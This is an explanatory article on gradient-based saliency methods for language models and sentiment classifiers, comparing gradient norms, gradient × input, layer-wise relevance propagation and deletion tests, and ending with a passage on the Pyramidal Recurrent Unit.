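# Gradient saliency and gradient coverage: using back-propagated gradients to explain which words drive a language model's predictions

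## What it means to ask which words drove a prediction

Gradient saliency is a family of methods for explaining the output of a neural network. For a given input and output, a researcher computes how fast the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and treats the parts with the largest rates of change as the ones that mattered. Researchers first developed the approach systematically for image classifiers, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) recounts, and then applied it to text. For text, it yields one number per word, which people usually display as a heatmap that shades some words in the sentence darker than others.

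Nobody can read the reason for a prediction from a model's millions or billions of learned parameters. Gradients are an attractive way to score how much each word mattered because they take little compute and need no extra training. But "mattered" has several meanings, and each way of computing the score commits the user to one of them.

### From words to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. It first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The network transforms these lists layer by layer and produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1.

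Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to all four would not change them. A sentiment classifier usually applies softmax to its logits too, but over a few labels instead of a vocabulary.

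To predict well, the network has to bring information forward from earlier words. Neural language models have mostly done this with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) or transformers. An LSTM processes one word at a time and carries a memory cell from each step to the next. Three gates control how much old memory to keep, how much new information to write and how much to pass on to the output. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the example "The two cars that he loves". When the network reaches "he", it can drop the plural "cars" from memory and store the singular pronoun, which it needs to predict "loves" rather than "love". LSTMs were the dominant sequence models from 2011 until transformers began to displace them in 2017, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

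A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position in the text. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes a weighted sum of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, giving larger weights to better matches, and adds the result to the current position's vector. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2025), the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", four words back. Attention can fetch that information in one step, while an LSTM has to carry it through "to", "the" and "cabinet".

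In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue against using attention weights to determine which words mattered, even though each word has one. A weight describes one point in the computation, and by then the vector it applies to may already contain information from other words. A gradient accounts for the whole path from the input embedding to the output.

### The gradient as a local slope

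Take one word in the context, with embedding e, and one output score S, say the logit of "all". Hold the rest of the text fixed. The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives of S with respect to each number in e, and it gives the first-order approximation

S(e + d) ≈ S(e) + gradient · d

where d is a small change to the embedding and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". Suppose the embedding has just two numbers and the gradient is (3, −1). Raising the first number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. Raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01.

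*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates the method with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The weights show how much each input affects the score, and the linear approximation is exact for a change d of any size in the input. A deep network is not linear, but it is approximately linear very close to a given input, and the gradient gives the weights of that approximation.

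Their inputs were pixels, which can get slightly brighter or darker, but there is in general no word at e + 0.01. Any real edit, such as deleting "not" or replacing "good" with "bad", jumps to another point in the embedding space. The formula still gives an answer for a jump, but the answer is not guaranteed to be close. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) identifies this linear assumption as the weak point of plain gradient scores. This seems to be the main thing that can go wrong.

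Back-propagation computes the gradient. The network first runs forward on the text and stores its intermediate results. The algorithm then works backward from the chosen output to the embeddings, multiplying by the derivative of each operation (the chain rule of calculus). According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), computing the full gradient often takes only about 4 to 5 times as much computation as evaluating the function once, though storing the intermediate results takes extra memory. The alternatives are much slower. A thousand-token text with 512 numbers per token, the embedding size of the original transformer, has 512,000 input numbers, and changing each one slightly to measure its effect would take a separate forward run. Deleting each token in turn would take 1,001 forward runs, including one on the intact text.

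### Gradients for explaining and gradients for training

Back-propagation is better known as the way networks learn. In training, the output of interest is the loss, a measure of error. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. It is about 0.8 if that word is "all", which had probability .44, and about 2.5 if it is "that", which had probability .08. Back-propagation gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter of the network, and the training procedure shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

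Explaining a prediction uses the same back-propagation as training, but keeps the parameters fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the input. The two gradients are easy to confuse at the embedding layer, because the embedding table is itself a parameter that training adjusts. If "the" occurs three times in a sentence, the training gradient for its row in the table adds together the contributions from all three positions. The input gradient is separate for each position, so a heatmap can shade one "the" dark and leave the other two pale.

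Parameter gradients can also serve as explanations, but they provide evidence about which training texts influenced a model, not about which words in a prompt did. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes a method called TracIn, which computes the dot product of the parameter gradients for a training example and a test example at several points in training, then sums the results. A high value means that learning from the training example pushed the parameters in a direction that also helped on the test example.

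### From a vector to one score per word

An input gradient has as many entries as the embedding, and a heatmap needs one number. There are four common ways to get it.

The squared-gradient score is the sum of the squares of the gradient's entries. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) uses this score and traces its roots to the 1990s. The L2 norm is the square root of that sum, and *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) uses it to estimate how much each input token contributes to vectors inside the network. The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) divides each word's L1 norm by the total for the sentence, so that each word gets a share. Gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient with the word's embedding, and *Extraction of Salient Sentences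 from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) applies it to movie reviews.

These are not interchangeable. Take three words with two-number embeddings:

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | Squared-gradient score | L2 norm | L1 norm | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −1) | (0.1, 0.2) | 10 | 3.16 | 4 | 0.1 |
| B | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 3 |
| C | (0.5, −2) | (1, 1) | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

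For word A, the squared score is 3² + (−1)² = 10, while gradient × input is 3 × 0.1 + (−1) × 0.2 = 0.1. All the norms rank A as the most important word and B as the least. Gradient × input ranks B first and gives A almost no effect, and if we ignore the sign, its order is exactly the reverse of the norms' order.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. To first order, the L2 norm is the largest change in the logit, per unit of step length, that a small step in the embedding could produce. If we add independent random noise with the same small variance to every number in the embedding, the variance of the resulting change in the logit is roughly the noise variance times the squared norm. Both quantities depend on the embedding's position only through the gradient at that point.

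Gradient × input comes from substituting d = −e into the first-order approximation, which sets the embedding to zero. The formula predicts that the score will change by −(gradient · e). Zeroing B should therefore lower the logit by 3, zeroing C should raise it by 1.5, and zeroing A should hardly matter, because A's embedding is already nearly zero. Denil and colleagues derived the same formula by representing each word as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the word's own entry and 0 everywhere else, and differentiating with respect to that 1. Gradient × input is then the slope of the output with respect to the entry that marks the word's presence. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that researchers who study the internal components of models later rediscovered the formula and called it attribution patching.

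Bastings and Filippova would call gradient norms measures of *sensitivity* and reserve *saliency* for scores like gradient × input, which estimate what the actual word contributed. Most of the literature uses "saliency" for both, but the distinction is a good one, and it suggests that gradient × input is closer to what people mean when they ask which words drove a prediction. However, the estimate relies on extrapolating all the way to a zero vector, which is not the same as a missing word.

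The sign of a score also matters. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's model-inspection software, the Learning Interpretability Tool, replaces "tedious" with "exciting" in the phrase "a sometimes tedious film". The classifier's prediction flips to positive with very high confidence, but the gradient norms barely change, because a norm doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. Signed scores can show this, at least in principle, but the sign may be wrong. On another sentence in the same tutorial, gradient × input gave the opposite signs to the other methods shown. Denil and colleagues, and the formula in the review by Sun and colleagues, discard the sign by taking the absolute value.

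Smaller decisions also affect the heatmap. Squaring exaggerates the contrast between words. With the same gradients, word A gets 62% of the total squared score but only 48% of the total L2 norm. When a model splits a word into several tokens, the user also has to choose how to combine their scores. For two tokens scoring 3 and −1.5, the sum is 1.5, the average is 0.75 and the maximum is 3.

### What to differentiate, and for which word

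The user first has to choose which output word to explain, because back-propagation to the input starts from a single number and a language model produces one for every word in its vocabulary. Users usually choose the word the model ranked highest, but they can also choose the word that actually came next, or any other. After "So long and thanks for", heatmaps for "all" and "the" explain different outputs, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

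The gradient can be taken of the logit, the probability or the loss. *GrAInS* (2025) defines the plain gradient method for either the logit or the loss, while Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, list logits and probabilities as the common targets. For a single target word, the probability and the loss give the same heatmap up to scale. The derivative of −log p is the derivative of p multiplied by −1/p, and that factor (about −2.3 when p is .44) is the same for every word in the context. Gradient norms therefore all grow by the same factor, while gradient × input scores also change sign. This scaling doesn't affect comparisons within one heatmap, but it does affect comparisons of raw gradient sizes between models, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits shrinks as the correct word's probability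 approaches 1.

The logit can give a very different map from the probability. Suppose a small change to a context word's embedding raises the logits of all four candidates equally. The gradient of the logit of "all" with respect to that embedding may be large, but the gradient of the probability of "all" is zero, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit to the probability because they wanted to isolate the class in question, and a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. This argument is convincing for generating images typical of a class, which is what they were doing. It is less convincing for next-word prediction, where a word's probability depends on how far its logit exceeds the others.

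Some published choices are less obvious. Denil and colleagues ran their classifier on a review, inverted its prediction, and differentiated the loss for the inverted label, reasoning that this label produced the greatest loss. Readers of a heatmap seldom learn about such choices, and many users never make them deliberately. According to its *Saliency* page, the current toolkit Interpreto still offers gradient saliency, and by default it uses logits and gradient × input and averages over a word's tokens.

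### Faithfulness and plausibility

Once all these choices are settled, a heatmap that looks sensible may be plausible, faithful or both. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

Sun and colleagues use the example "the movie is fascinating", which a classifier labels positive and a heatmap explains by shading "fascinating". Most readers would accept this heatmap because it fits their own understanding of English, but that doesn't show which word the classifier used. If the classifier relied on "movie", because positive reviews in its training data happened to use that word more often, the heatmap would be persuasive but wrong, and a correct one shading "movie" would look like a malfunction. Readers can't tell which heatmap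 is right by studying them more closely, because the information they need is in the network.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. They extend the point to studies that measure whether explanations help users. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't explain how the model reached its answers. But a judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than with no explanation.

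Plausibility may still matter a lot to someone designing a product for the public, but it can mislead a developer trying to find out why a model fails. As Bastings and Filippova note, the model need not agree with human intuition, and the cases where it disagrees are often the ones the developer is looking for.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than require strict faithfulness. Any explanation much simpler than the network leaves something out, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. A heatmap leaves out how words combine, because it treats each word's contribution as separate. In "the movie is not fascinating", the negative verdict depends on "not" and "fascinating" together, which two separate numbers can't show.

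Evidence of faithfulness has to come from a test that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a minimal test, drawn from earlier work on images, in which the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. If a method still produces the same explanation, it explains nothing about the model. A more direct test deletes the highest-scoring words and measures how much the prediction changes. Bastings and Filippova point out that a sentence with words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange and not because an important word is gone. Every available test is likewise only a proxy for faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

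Even an imperfect test of a heatmap is much better than inspection alone. In the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial, a small sentiment classifier labels a film review negative, and the gradient norms give substantial weight to "actress" and "her". The tutorial then changes these words to "actor" and "his", and the model makes the same prediction with about the same confidence. For that review, this is enough to reject the explanation the heatmap most readily suggests, which is that the model is sexist. The example is a single sentence, however, and the swap tests only whether gender mattered, not whether the model used those words in some other way.

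## Squared gradients on a sentiment classifier, checked by deleting words

The squared-gradient score comes from a method for choosing between networks. In 1995 Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek, in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*, reasoned that a network that has fitted the noise in its training data will react strongly to tiny changes in its input. They trained a small network 50 times from different random starting weights and, for each trained version, summed the squared length of the gradient over the training examples. They expected the version with the lowest total to do best on new data. They tested this on a sine wave and a bell curve, each with and without noise. Both functions have a single input, so the experiments could not test whether the score ranks inputs well. The correlation between the total and the error on new data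 ranged from 0.09 to 0.87, and an index that also used second derivatives did better in all four experiments.

Ecologists then used the same sum to work out which inputs matter. In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods on a network that predicted the density of brown trout nests from habitat characteristics. They found partial derivatives the most useful because they gave the most complete results. Perturbing the inputs also ranked them well, but the rankings were less stable.

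*Assessing the Contribution of the Environmental Parameters to Eutrophication* (Hadjisolomou, Stefanidis and colleagues, 2016) applied the derivative method to algae in a Greek lake. For each of seven inputs, the researchers squared the derivative of the predicted chlorophyll level with respect to that input, added the squares over the observations and compared the totals. Water temperature got 50% and dissolved phosphorus 17%. Dissolved nitrogen came last, but the network evidently still needed it, because every version without nitrogen as an input predicted worse than the versions that had it. The researchers warned against underestimating nitrogen.

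For a sentence, the sum is taken over the entries of one word's gradient, so it describes a single prediction rather than the model in general, as the lake totals do by summing over many observations.

In between, Simonyan and colleagues computed gradients for image classifiers. They took absolute values instead of squares, and for each pixel kept the largest of the three colour channels. To test the resulting maps, they combined them with colour-based segmentation and drew boxes around the objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. The boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although nobody had trained the network to locate objects. So large gradients tend to fall on the object, as people expect, but this isn't direct evidence of what the classifier used.

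### A heatmap with one cell per embedding dimension

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the image method to word embeddings. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. People had labelled each sentence, and each phrase inside it, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers trained three networks with 60 numbers per embedding: a simple recurrent network without gates, an LSTM, and a bidirectional LSTM, which is a pair of LSTMs that read the sentence in opposite directions. On whole sentences, the networks chose the right label out of five 42.9%, 46.9% and 48.8% of the time, respectively. When the choice was only between positive and negative, they were right 85.0%, 87.0% and 87.8% of the time.

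Li and colleagues took the absolute value of every partial derivative and plotted the whole gradient matrix, rather than reducing it to one score per word. In their plot of "I hate the movie", each word has a row of 60 cells. They derived the method for the class score but plotted derivatives of the loss.

For "I hate the movie", all three networks had a bright row at "hate". The other rows were fainter for the LSTM than for the simple network, and almost blank for the bidirectional LSTM. After "that I saw last night" was added, "hate" was still visible in all three, but the simple network also had high values on words unrelated to sentiment. Li and colleagues concluded that the LSTM succeeds because it focuses more sharply on key words, and suggested that its gates filter out the rest.

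Their third sentence makes that conclusion hard to accept. The simple network correctly labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" very negative, although its heatmap was bright only over the second clause. When the researchers gave it "though the plot is interesting" alone, it confidently labelled the clause positive. The label for the full sentence must therefore have depended on "I hate the movie", so the pale heatmap over those words did not mean that the network had lost the beginning of the sentence by the time it reached the end.

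Li and colleagues reported this as a limitation and suggested that first derivatives are too rough an approximation for a highly nonlinear network. A derivative measures the effect of a further small change. A word like "hate" can therefore have a small gradient even when the classification depends on it, for instance because it has saturated some units, which then barely respond to small changes.

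The same problem probably affects another of Li and colleagues' results. They trained a network to read a sentence, compress it and write it out again, and computed gradients for each word it wrote. When the network was about to write "hate", the gradients were large around "hate" in the input, which looks like a sensible alignment. Later in the sentence, when it was about to write "boring", the gradients were larger on "plot" and "is", which it had just written, than on "boring" in the input. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the input's influence fades as the network writes. But "the plot is" fits "interesting" just as well as "boring", so a network that gets the word right must have taken it from the input.

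I think the good result on "I hate the movie" would count for little without the larger tests that followed. Li and colleagues also scored words by how far each embedding lies from the sentence's average embedding. This measure uses no gradient and ignores everything the network does after the embedding layer, but it highlighted the sentiment words well too. A heatmap can therefore pick out "hate" without containing any information about how the network combined the words.

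### One score per word, and the loss of sign

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, took the bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had released and gave each word its squared-gradient score, computed from the class score. Adding these word scores over the whole sentence gives the squared length of the full gradient, so each word's score is its share of that total:

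score(word 1) + score(word 2) + … = ‖gradient of the class score‖²

For example, if three words have squared-gradient scores of 10, 2 and 4.25, the total is 16.25. This total measures how steep the class score is at this sentence, not the class score itself, and it can be large whether the classifier favours or rejects the class.

The heatmaps didn't separate words that supported the label from words that counted against it. "Thrilling", "master" and "must-see" got fairly high scores in some sentences when the class to explain was "very negative", and so did "difficult" when the class was "very positive".

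Squaring is only part of the reason. Suppose an embedding were a single number, and the score for "very negative" rose by 3 for each unit increase in that number. Compared with a word at zero, a word at +2 raises the score by 6 and a word at −2 lowers it by 6. The squared-gradient score is 9 for both. Keeping the sign of the slope would not help, because the slope is +3 in both cases. The two words differ in their embeddings, and gradient × input accounts for this by multiplying the slope by the embedding. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about images. The gradient at a pixel gives a direction in colour space that would raise the score, but it doesn't directly show whether that part of the image is evidence for or against the class.

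### Sharing out the score instead

Arras and colleagues compared the squared gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) had introduced for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the class score and divides it among the inputs, working backward one layer at a time. On the LSTM it goes as follows:

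1. Run the network forward on the sentence and store the value of every unit.
2. Give the output unit for the chosen class a relevance equal to its score, and give the other output units zero.
3. Where a unit's value is a weighted sum, divide its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed to the sum.
4. Pass relevance unchanged through activation functions such as tanh.
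5. Where the network multiplied a signal by a gate, give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.
6. At the embeddings, add up the 60 relevances belonging to each word.

In step 3, if unit *i* has value zᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to unit *j*, whose value is zⱼ and whose relevance is Rⱼ, then *i* receives

(zᵢ × wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

and adds it to whatever it receives from other units. Take a unit with value 2, made up of a contribution of 3 from one input and −1 from another, and suppose its relevance is 4. The first input receives (3/2) × 4 = 6 and the second receives (−1/2) × 4 = −2. The total is still 4, and the input that pulled the other way gets a negative share. If the contributions nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the shares become enormous, so in practice the formula adds a small stabilising number to the denominator.

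The core of the method is conservation, the requirement that the total stay the same from layer to layer. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out. But conservation alone doesn't make an explanation good. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which every input gets a share in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. The shares add up correctly, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, so the rule, like squaring, loses whether each input counted for or against the prediction. LRP is a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

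Step 5 was new, because Bach and colleagues had no rule for an LSTM's gates, which multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1. Arras and colleagues argued that giving a gate its own share of relevance would count its effect twice. A nearly closed gate already makes the product small in the forward pass, so the product contributes little to the next sum and receives little relevance.

Gradient × input double-counts the product of a gate and a signal. If a gate of 0.2 multiplies a signal of 5, the product is 1. The slope with respect to the gate is 5, so the gate's share is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The slope with respect to the signal is 0.2, so the signal's share is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The shares add up to 2, twice the product they are supposed to explain. The LRP rule avoids this, but it gives no relevance through the gate to a word that matters only because it opens or closes that gate.

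The signed scores showed some patterns that squared gradients can't. In "do n't waste your money", "waste" had positive relevance for the class "very negative", and "n't" had negative relevance. When "n't" came before a favourable word such as "funny", it counted in favour of the negative label. In a 2019 follow-up, Arras and colleagues averaged the LRP scores in 213 two-word phrases pairing a negation with a positive word, all of which the classifier had labelled negative. The average was 2.5 for the negations and −1.4 for the positive words.

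They also used the maps to investigate mistakes. The classifier got "it never fails to engage us" wrong, and the LRP map indicated that "never" had not affected the prediction. Yet it labelled "engages us" positive and "never engages us" negative, so it could handle the word in a simpler sentence. The researchers suggested that the strong sentiment of "fails" had outweighed "never". This is a sensible way to use a heatmap, because they tested the hypothesis it suggested on extra sentences.

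For a broader view, the 2017 study scored every word in all 2,210 test sentences for the class "very positive" and listed the extremes:

| | Squared gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest | broken-down, wall, execution, lackadaisical, milestone, unreality, soldier, mournfully, insight, disorienting | funnier, charm, polished, gorgeous, excellent, screen, honest, wall, confidence, perfectly |
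| Ten lowest | into, what, that, a, do, of, all, ca, in, 's | wrong, n't, forgettable, shame, little, predictable, overblown, trying, lacking, nonsense |

The LRP lists look much better, apart from "wall" and "screen". The squared gradient put vivid words of any sentiment at the top and grammatical filler at the bottom. But preferring the list that contains "gorgeous" is a judgment of plausibility, not faithfulness. Another reason not to rely on these lists is that they pool raw scores from different sentences, so one sentence where the class score is steep can put several of its words near the top.

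### The deletion test

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed, a method now called occlusion. For text, the researcher sets one word's embedding to zero, runs the network again, and scores the word by how much the class score or class probability falls. LRP takes much less compute because, like gradients, it needs only one backward pass.

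The deletion test uses the same operation to grade other methods. It ranks the regions of an image by a heatmap, disturbs them in that order and measures how quickly the class score falls. Bach and colleagues tried it on black-and-white images, and Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs. On three large image collections, LRP did better than gradient norms.

In 2017 Arras and colleagues ran two versions of the deletion test on the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted up to five words, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how far accuracy fell. In misclassified sentences, they started with the lowest-scored words and measured how far accuracy rose. This second version is meant to find words that count against the true label, since removing them should help the classifier predict it. Deleting words by their LRP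 scores changed accuracy the most in both versions. In the second, the squared gradient did worse than deleting words at random.

The 2019 comparison covered more methods and removed up to three words. Arras and colleagues scaled the results so that random removal scores 0 and removal guided by occlusion, based on the fall in probability, scores 100. If random removal lowered accuracy by 10 points and occlusion-guided removal lowered it by 50, a method that scored 35 would have lowered it by 24.

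| Method | Highest-scored words removed | Lowest-scored words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional split between gate and signal | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, split by absolute size | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion, fall in class score | 96 | 50 |
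| Occlusion, fall in probability | 100 | 100 |

Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, splits the network's internal state into a part due to the chosen word and a part due to everything else. The standard deviations were below 16 in the first column and below 5 in the second, so the differences between 92, 96 and 97 are too small to support a conclusion. The gaps between the squared gradient, gradient × input and the best version of LRP are much larger.

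The −18 arises because the squared gradient measures how sensitive the classifier is to a word, but not which label the word pushes it toward. Correcting a misclassified sentence requires deleting a word that pushes the classifier toward the wrong label, which random removal sometimes does. The squared gradient gives such words high scores, so removing the lowest-scoring words first deletes "of" and "into" and leaves the misleading words in place. An unsigned score is unlikely to do well on this test, however accurately it measures sensitivity.

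The lack of a sign is also a disadvantage in the first column. The top of a squared-gradient ranking mixes words that support the correct label with words that oppose it, and removing an opposing word strengthens the correct prediction. The 35 could therefore be due to the missing sign, a poor ranking of importance, or both. Repeating the test with the LRP scores ranked by absolute value would have helped separate these causes.

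LRP's results depend almost entirely on the rule for gates. LRP matched occlusion in the first column when the signal received all the relevance, but did no better than chance when the gate and signal shared it equally. The results therefore show only that one version of LRP worked on this LSTM.

LRP's 49 in the second column is better than it looks, because LRP was explaining the class score, and occlusion based on that score reached only 50. Only occlusion based on probability reached 100, and probability, like accuracy, takes the competing labels into account. Much of LRP's shortfall probably comes from explaining the class score instead of the probability.

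### Sensitivity and contribution

A defender of squared gradients can reply that these tests judge them by the wrong standard. Montavon and colleagues, using a car detector as their example, say that sensitivity analysis explains what would make an image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) illustrates this with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The classifier correctly answers "rooster", but the gradient map highlights the flowers. The map is correct as a map of sensitivity, even though the flowers aren't evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the bird and probably raise the score.

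The reply also helps explain the simple network's heatmap for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Adjusting "interesting" may well have changed the prediction more easily than adjusting "hate", even though the prediction was based on "hate". On this reading, the heatmap correctly showed how sensitive the prediction was to each word, and the mistake was to assume it showed which words the network had used.

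This is a fair defence of the score, but not of the usual reading of it as a map of which words led to the label. The score suits other purposes, such as finding where a classifier is fragile. A natural check for that use is to make small changes, like swapping a word for a near-synonym, and see whether the label flips at the high-scoring positions. Deleting a word is a large change, so it is a poor test of how well the squared gradient measures local sensitivity.

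### Problems with deleting words

The more basic objection, that deleting words produces strange input, applies to these experiments too. Deleting "waste" from "do n't waste your money" leaves "do n't your money", which no reviewer would write. Some details of the experiments reduce this problem. The classifier was trained on phrases as well as full sentences, so its training data included fragments, though not sentences with words missing from the middle. Results were similar whether the gap was closed or filled with a zero vector. The scale also subtracts the effect of deleting random words, which damages the sentence too. But deleting a verb does more damage than deleting "the", so this baseline can't remove the problem completely, and later work on large language models found further flaws in deletion tests.

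The test also favours occlusion, because both remove words and measure the drop. Almost by construction, occlusion picks the best first word to remove. Arras and colleagues recognised this, so they used occlusion as the 100 mark. A score of 97 therefore means that LRP found damaging deletions about as well as trying them all, with much less computation, not that its explanations were 97% faithful.

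To get a test with a known answer, the same researchers trained very small LSTMs, with one hidden unit each, to do arithmetic. Each input is a sequence of number pairs. Two positions hold the numbers that matter, in the first slot of the pair, and the others hold distractors in the second slot:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slot | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second slot | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

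The correct output is 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 in the addition task and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 in the subtraction task. A good explanation should give position 2 a score that tracks the first number, position 4 a score that tracks the second (with a minus sign for subtraction), and the distractors a score of zero. The researchers trained 50 networks per task and tested each on 2,500 sequences.

They left the squared gradient out of the results because it performed poorly. This makes sense because a network can solve the addition task by adding up the first slots. Its output then has a slope of 1 with respect to the first slot at every position, including those with a zero, so all five positions get the same squared-gradient score regardless of the numbers. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the value in the slot and gets 0, 0.7, 0, 0.9 and 0, which are the correct scores.

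On addition, gradient × input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and the signal-takes-all version of LRP succeeded, with correlations above 99.9% between the scores and the two numbers. Subtraction is harder because the network's output depends on which number came first. Gradient × input and LRP still put over 98% of the total score on the two relevant positions. Contextual decomposition failed, and so did occlusion, which put only 25% of the score there and had a correlation of −69% with the second number instead of the ideal −100%.

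Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the network had always seen two relevant numbers in training and had no sensible response when one was missing. If they are right, the objection about unnatural input describes a problem that occurs in practice, since removing an input made occlusion give wrong results on a task with a known answer. The deletion test also removes inputs, and it is used to evaluate every other method.

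The arithmetic tasks don't show which method is best for film reviews, however. Gradient × input did about as well as LRP on both tasks, but on the sentiment classifier it scored only 66 to LRP's 97. The output in the arithmetic tasks is a linear function of the relevant numbers, so a first-order approximation is exact. The researchers therefore treat the tasks as a minimum requirement. They consider a method suspect if it fails, but one that passes may still fail on a real sentence.

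## Gradient heatmaps and gradient coverage in a comparison of two language models

Mehta, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues (2018), in *Pyramidal Recurrent Unit for Language Modeling*, used the squared-gradient score to compare two language models. They had designed a replacement for the LSTM that predicted text better, and they looked at gradients to find out why. They concluded that the new model gave more weight to helpful context words, used more features of its input and updated more of its parameters at each training step. The gradients they plotted are weak evidence for the first conclusion and are barely relevant to the other two.

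### The models and their perplexities

The Pyramidal Recurrent Unit (PRU) keeps the LSTM's memory cell and gates but computes them differently. An LSTM multiplies the current word's embedding by one matrix and the context vector (its output from the previous step) by another. The PRU makes a second, half-length copy of the embedding by averaging neighbouring entries, multiplies the two versions by separate matrices and joins the results. It also splits the context vector into groups, each with its own small matrix, which saves weights and so allows longer context vectors. With 1,400 units in four groups, each gate needs 4 × 350 × 350 = 490,000 weights for the context instead of 1,400 × 1,400 = 1,960,000.

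The researchers trained both kinds of network to predict the next word and measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per word. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 60 words, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 60. The researchers used two datasets, the Penn Treebank, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles about twice as large. They also put the PRU into AWD-LSTM, a three-layer LSTM from *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) with strong measures against overfitting. The table gives perplexities on the test text and parameter counts in millions.

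| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1,000 units | 66.29 (20M) | 75.08 (29M) |
| LSTM, 1,400 units | 68.55 (33M) | 74.44 (42M) |
| PRU, 1,000 units, one group | 67.78 (19M) | 76.59 (28M) |
| PRU, 1,400 units, four groups | 62.42 (19M) | 72.77 (28M) |
| AWD-LSTM, fine-tuned | 57.3 (24M) | 65.8 (33M) |
| AWD-LSTM with PRU, fine-tuned | 56.56 (19M) | 64.53 (28M) |

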